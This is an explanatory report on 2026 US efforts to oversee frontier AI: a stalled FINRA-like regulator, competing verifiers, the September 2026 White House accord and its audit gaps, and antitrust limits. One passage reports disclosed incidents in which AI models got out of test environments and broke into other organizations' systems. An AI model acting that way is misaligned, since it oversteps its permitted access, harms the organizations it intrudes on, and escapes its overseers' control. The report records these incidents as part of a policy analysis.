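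According to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Claims Journal, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it by mid-July. The regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as FINRA does. Officials hoped to satisfy both banks worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. Both industries would help set the standards.

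### Why the draft order stalled

In August officials circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft. White House officials wanted the organization to test advanced models for risks before wide release. The text is not public, and reports do not establish whether developers would have had to join or who would have paid for it.

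Senior officials briefed President Trump and companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in the middle of the month. Trump then spoke to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg during the week of August 17. A senior White House official told Business Insider that Zuckerberg objected to the regulator. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), which summarizes that report, adds that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to scrap the plan. Zuckerberg argued instead that the regulator's leaders should share Trump's preference for light regulation.

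By then Sacks had turned against a government-backed regulator. He mocked Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). On an August 21 podcast he proposed copying the film industry's voluntary ratings, according to 张's *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构*, another account of the Business Insider report. Under such a system, the hospital-hacking model might get the equivalent of an adults-only rating and still go on sale.

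A week later, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) reported that progress on the order had stalled. Nobody has publicly explained why. Lobbying is a plausible cause, since Zuckerberg and Sacks had both intervened shortly before, and Sacks had helped stop an order in May. But the plan was still under discussion in early September, and none of the major developers had publicly supported or opposed the White House version. The support for Hassabis's essay did not lead to pressure to sign the order.

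Zuckerberg's influence on the voluntary accord that replaced the plan is better documented. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the accord, which companies signed on September 29, partly to Zuckerberg's thinking at a state dinner the week before.

### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit, but brokers can't ignore it. Its power comes from several connected parts:

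1. **Membership.** Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, and one that it expels can no longer do that business.
2. **Fees.** Members pay for the organization through charges on matters such as their revenue, staff and trades.
3. **Rules.** FINRA drafts a rule and sends it to the SEC, which usually invites public comment before approving or rejecting it. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.
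4. **Examinations.** FINRA's staff inspect members' records and question employees, visiting riskier firms more often.
5. **Discipline.** If the staff find a violation and the firm contests it, a hearing panel decides. It can impose a fine, suspension or expulsion. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.
6. **Supervision.** The SEC inspects FINRA itself and can punish it for failing to enforce the rules.

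Hassabis's body would eventually decide whether an AI product could enter the market. FINRA mainly polices how brokers behave and has little part in approving new investment products, according to 凤凰网's *消息称扎克伯格与特朗普通话 反对建立全国AI监管机构* (2026). FINRA's experience is therefore a better guide to running inspections than to judging a model that could hack hospitals.

### What needs a statute

Trump could have set up a voluntary version of this system by executive order, but most of FINRA's powers come from Congress. The table compares the two, drawing partly on Thomas's proposals for a temporary body.

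| Part of the system | What Congress provided for FINRA | What a President could do alone for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A legal duty to join | Invite developers, and prefer those that comply when agencies buy AI |
| Fees | Power to charge members | Encourage companies to contribute |
| Rules | Legal force once the SEC approves them | Have CAISI approve voluntary guidelines |
| Discipline | Fines and expulsion from the business | Cancel or refuse federal contracts, within procurement law |
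| Supervision | SEC authority over brokers and FINRA | Assign an agency to advise the body |
| Antitrust | Protection for much of what the SEC supervises | Sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants some protection |

Without a new law, the SEC would have been an odd choice to supervise the industry regulator. It can demand honest disclosures from companies that sell shares, but it has no general legal power over what an AI model can do. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit authority to oversee self-regulatory organizations. Thomas's examples contradict this, since Congress has given similar roles to other agencies in futures trading, electricity and horse racing. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI, which already has people who can test frontier models.

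An executive order might therefore have produced something close to a government-sponsored Frontier Model Forum. That would still have been an improvement if it gave an outside body regular access to unreleased models, but a developer that disliked the body's findings could have left.

### The constitutional limits

Congress could not let AI developers regulate one another without government control. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help the government regulate but may not make the final decisions. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law under which producers proposed prices and a government commission set them.

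Alpine Securities, a small Utah brokerage, used the doctrine to challenge FINRA. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine's expulsion for misusing customers' money, and in 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel it for allegedly violating an order to stop the misuse. Expulsion through the faster proceeding would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it. Alpine sued, arguing that a private organization was exercising government power without enough supervision.

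In November 2024 a divided federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine in that proceeding until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The judges reasoned that Alpine would probably go out of business before the SEC could review its expulsion, so FINRA's decision would in effect be final. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, so FINRA could continue its hearing. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

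A ban on releasing one AI model is less drastic than expulsion, but a startup with a single product might not survive a long ban. Under the safest design, the private body would test the model and recommend a ban, and a government official would decide whether to impose it. In an emergency, the official could act on the body's evidence within hours.

The court left open a broader challenge under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which controls who can choose officials with significant federal power. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA's leaders exercise such power without a valid appointment, and that a similar regulator for AI would be unconstitutional for the same reason. His employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made that argument in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

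Thomas wants a board that the President cannot remove, because Presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. His plan would lose this attraction, one of its main ones, if a court considered the board members federal officers, because the court would probably rule that the government must appoint them and can remove them.

### Verifiers that compete for clients

A rival design would replace the single regulator with several. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark describe this approach, which they call "regulatory markets," in papers from 2019 and 2023. The government would set the required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that show they can achieve it. Each AI company would have to hire one. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government would withdraw the license of any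 that failed.

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a plan in which companies choose whether to hire an "independent verification organization." Companies that pass its checks get some protection in lawsuits. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, took a similar approach but stalled in committee. The House's FRONTIER Act uses the same term but requires the largest developers to hire such an organization.

Competition could help because nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model. One verifier might specialize in attacking safeguards and another in examining a model's internal workings, whereas a single regulator might commit everyone to a poor method. But competition also gives verifiers an incentive to be lenient. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators that AI companies pay to the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the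 sellers of the risky securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

The government might struggle to tell a lenient verifier from a careful one because catastrophes are so rare. If six developers each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year under good verifiers, and the risks were independent, the chance of five years without one would be 0.99^30, or 74 percent. With bad verifiers and a 3 percent annual risk per developer, it would still be 0.97^30, or 40 percent. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the verifiers were good. Officials would have to repeat some of the tests themselves, which requires the expertise that private verifiers were supposed to provide.

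### Expertise and speed against capture

The best argument for a private regulator is that it can hire people the government can't. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. A hundred of them would cost $100 million, ten times the initial budget of NIST's testing center. Congress could let a public agency pay such salaries and charge developers for them, but Thomas doubts that Congress would, because it has never given a direct regulator both powers.

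Government review would reduce a private body's advantage in speed. Hassabis wants the tests revised about every three months, but the SEC can take up to 240 days to rule on a FINRA proposal after publishing it. An AI supervisor could speed this up by approving a general method and letting the private body change individual tests, but that would also make it easier for the private body to weaken a test without anyone noticing.

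FINRA's history gives reason to worry about that. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, had failed to police dealers who were coordinating prices at investors' expense. The reforms that followed gave people from outside the industry a board majority, and FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry hold the majority again, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026).

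Critics also consider FINRA's enforcement weak. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, who said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to comply. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none, though a consulting firm identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The consultants advise securities litigation firms, so they may have been inclined to find fault.

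These problems would probably be worse in AI because it has so few leading developers. If six companies shared the regulator's costs equally, each would supply 17 percent of its budget. Expelling one would disrupt a large part of the market, so a threat to do so would be hard to believe. If four competing verifiers shared those six clients, each would typically have one or two, and could also lose half its income or more by failing a model.

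Thomas argues that rivals would want each other inspected, since each rule burdens some companies more than others. This incentive could work in a dispute over safeguards, because a company with good safeguards would want strict tests. It would fail where all the developers want the same thing, such as freedom to use untested models internally. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so some rivals are financially linked.

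He would reduce the developers' financial influence by charging the companies that supply computing power. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft are major suppliers as well as AI developers, so much of the money would still come from the same companies. A fee that Congress set in advance and no company could withhold would protect the regulator better.

Hassabis and Thomas also differ on who should decide which developers belong to the body. Hassabis would let the body itself choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so existing members might choose ones that burden a new competitor or exempt their own products. Thomas would leave that decision to the government. He would also bind foreign developers to the rules without giving them a vote, and make American companies that host those developers' models responsible for compliance.

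Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, concludes from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. For AI, such a body could sensibly hire the experts, develop the tests and inspect the companies. The government would keep the power to rewrite a weak rule, repeat a test and decide whether a model capable of hacking a hospital can be sold.

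## The White House accord of September 2026

After the plan for an industry regulator stalled, the Trump administration turned to voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he called "morally binding". The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

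### What the six companies promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. xAI is part of Musk's SpaceX, so officials now list SpaceX as the sixth company. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both develop their own models. They also sell access to some of the signers' models, so the accord indirectly covers part of their AI business.

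AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but the Trump administration uses it for all AI. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Despite its broad name, the accord's promises apply only to companies that train and deploy frontier models.

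The signed text takes up one page. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of it. Each company commits to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into other systems.
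2. An internal team to check that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They acknowledged that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

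The phrase "as intended" is the weak point because each company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer requires staff to review the network logs from model tests every Monday. On a Tuesday, a model under test breaks into another company's servers, and the staff find out six days later. An auditor could truthfully report that the control worked as intended. Only an auditor with a mandate to judge the rule itself would object that a weekly review is too slow. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the general point in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

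### Why they signed

The promise about hacking followed a series of embarrassing disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. Several executives had also called for slower development of frontier AI. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

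Zuckerberg had objected to the industry regulator in August and then helped shape the accord. It suited him because it let Meta choose its own auditor and gave no outside body power over its releases. The other signers also avoided a regulator, at least for a time. Congress was already struggling to agree on a federal law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus in Congress was "elusive", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the Senate's bipartisan talks had stalled. The accord did not cause this impasse, but it gave opponents of a law an alternative to cite.

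Amodei got much less than he asked for in June, when he called for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. He told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words. David Sacks treated it more as an achievement and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had spent much of the year fighting the administration, so refusing to sign would have hurt the company. Amodei's signature therefore doesn't show that he thought the terms were adequate.

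The companies also had legal reasons to sign. Duball reports that Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its share prospectus, and that OpenAI faced a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. A developer that can show a jury its internal controls and an auditor's report has a better defense against a negligence claim. But a public promise can create liability. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a false claim about an audit as deception, and investors in a listed company could sue over it.

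### The task force and the December deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

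Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the administration. Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and has no regulatory power over AI developers, so the task force depends on persuasion and on the powers its members hold in their other jobs.

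The September text contained no dates. The task force agreed on some with the companies on December 3, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
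| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the roadmaps are to cover cybersecurity and biosecurity, and the controls are to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term nobody has defined.

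A company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for adopting minimum standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The contract might therefore leave the standards unspecified or refer to whatever the company later adopts. The board committee's first meeting is due on the same day as the standards, so the directors may have little to review except plans.

The accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire a firm on December 31, receive its first report in 2028 and still meet every date in the table. The report would go to the board committee, and the accord does not require the company to give it to the government, its customers or the public. The roadmap is the only item in the table that companies have agreed to announce, so outsiders might not learn which firm a company hired.

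Faisal reports that the task force will now communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' joint research group. OpenAI had said that the forum would not lobby, but passing the companies' views on safety standards to senior officials comes close to lobbying, even if the forum limits itself to technical matters. Little of this communication may appear in disclosure reports, because lobbying law exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information.

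### Who pays the auditor and sets the scope

The accord lets each developer choose and pay its auditor and negotiate what the auditor may examine. An auditor that reports serious problems risks losing the client, and a developer can keep an embarrassing system out of the contract.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how much such arrangements matter in another industry. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants in the experiment, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less.

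The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. AI auditors would probably be harder to keep honest than pollution auditors, because someone can catch a false pollution reading by measuring again, but two honest experts could disagree about whether an AI company's monitoring works.

American companies that sell shares to the public also pay their own auditors. The main law limiting this conflict of interest is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, which gave Andersen a strong reason to keep Enron's managers happy.

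| | Financial audit of a listed company | Audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor | A board committee of independent directors | Not specified |
| Other work the auditor may sell the client | Not bookkeeping, designing financial systems or several other services | Not specified |
| Standard | Published accounting and auditing rules | The company's own controls |
| Who inspects the auditor | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nobody |
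| When and to whom it reports | Every year, in a published opinion | To a board committee, with no date |

Even this system often fails. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Clayton knows the system well because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020.

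Meta has operated under a binding version of the accord's structure. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required the company, then called Facebook, to hire an outside assessor for its privacy program. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that period, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained users' data. A 2019 settlement added a $5 billion fine, required an independent privacy committee on the board and let the commission approve or remove the assessor. The accord includes a similar committee but gives the government no say over the auditor.

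Auditors can already earn credentials in related fields. Accreditation bodies check the firms that certify companies under ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI, and licensed accountants perform SOC 2 examinations of how companies protect data. AICPA, the accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, have announced a service that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of agents. None of these credentials shows that a firm can tell whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon or break out of a test.

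*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposed four levels of assurance to make audits easier to compare. They range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The accord doesn't specify which level of audit a company must buy.

Audit executives have been among the accord's most specific critics. Avani Desai (2026), who runs the cybersecurity and AI audit firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside reviews of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from another audit firm, A-LIGN, also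 argues for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones.

Both firms sell such services and would benefit if developers had to hire accredited auditors. Strict accreditation could also exclude research groups that understand AI models better than accountants do. But Desai is right about the gaps, and she concedes that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified for the whole job.

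The companies could close several of these gaps without a law. Their board committees could hire the auditors, refuse any firm that had helped design the controls, and publish the scope and main findings of each audit. That would work less well at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who displease him. From 2028, Illinois will require audits by firms with no financial interest in the developer, and the House's FRONTIER Act would add government-licensed evaluators for the largest developers.

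### The 2023 commitments

The accord is the second set of AI safety promises that a White House has collected. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. All six signers of the 2026 accord except xAI had made the earlier promises.

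In 2023, the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publicly report their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The 2026 accord covers fewer subjects and drops the promise to report publicly, but it adds a regular outside check on a company's own controls and makes directors responsible for following up.

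In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured how well companies had kept the earlier promises. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to all 16 companies' public disclosures. The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

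The scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would have scored zero, and companies have some reason to keep details of their security from thieves. The study also had no comparison group of similar companies that had made no promises, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behavior. It does show that two years after a company made a public promise to the White House, the public could still be unable to tell whether the company had kept it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

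Vague wording makes the lack of an enforcer a bigger problem. The 2023 signers promised to publish reports on "significant" new public releases. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published no safety report for about three weeks. Critics said Google had broken its promise, and Google called the release experimental. Without an enforcer, nobody had to decide who was right. A dispute over whether a company's AI auditor is "independent" could also go unresolved.

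The December deadlines are easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because a company either hires an auditor by December 31 or doesn't. But the steps that are easiest to prove, such as signing a contract and holding a meeting, are the weakest evidence that a company's models are safe.

### Antitrust limits on joint safety measures

The six companies are competitors, so their agreement to set safety standards together could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts generally weigh the benefits of a joint technical standard against any harm to competition, and a promise by each company to hire an auditor should easily pass that test. An agreement to slow development or delay releases is much riskier, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to limit supply.

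Such an agreement may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Developers who want to slow down together argue something similar when they say the race pushes every company to cut corners.

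Companies can also abuse an ordinary safety standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won the vote by 394 to 390, and the Supreme Court held that they could be liable. Large AI developers could do something similar by agreeing on a safeguard that an open-weight competitor cannot provide.

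Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Sacks and others objected to a waiver. Safety talks between companies are risky because discussing when a model will be safe enough to release also means discussing when a rival's product will reach the market. Companies that know each other's release plans can compete less hard, charge more or keep a newcomer out.

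A waiver from the administration would also give limited protection. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it can't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, and customers who win can collect three times their losses. Only Congress can remove that risk. It did so narrowly in 2015, when it exempted companies that share technical information about cyberattacks. A similar exemption for AI could let companies share test results and information about dangerous model behavior and ways around safeguards, but not prices or release dates.

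On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The claim looks weak if public statements are the only evidence, because several executives can reach the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had harmed them.

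Eleven days later, all four companies joined a signed agreement to meet regularly about safety standards. The agreement gives future plaintiffs clearer evidence of cooperation, although the promises concern controls and audits rather than a slowdown. Trump's signature does not make the companies immune from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

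In November, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the problem. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose whom to ask, so the answers may not represent the whole profession. Still, guidance would suit most of what the accord requires. The Justice Department already reviews proposed joint projects and states whether it would challenge them, so the six companies could submit their plan for shared standards before the January deadline.

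Guidance would help less with a coordinated slowdown, which the department might refuse to approve. But antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. Developers that want everyone to slow down therefore face less antitrust risk if they lobby Congress for a binding rule than if they agree to one among themselves.
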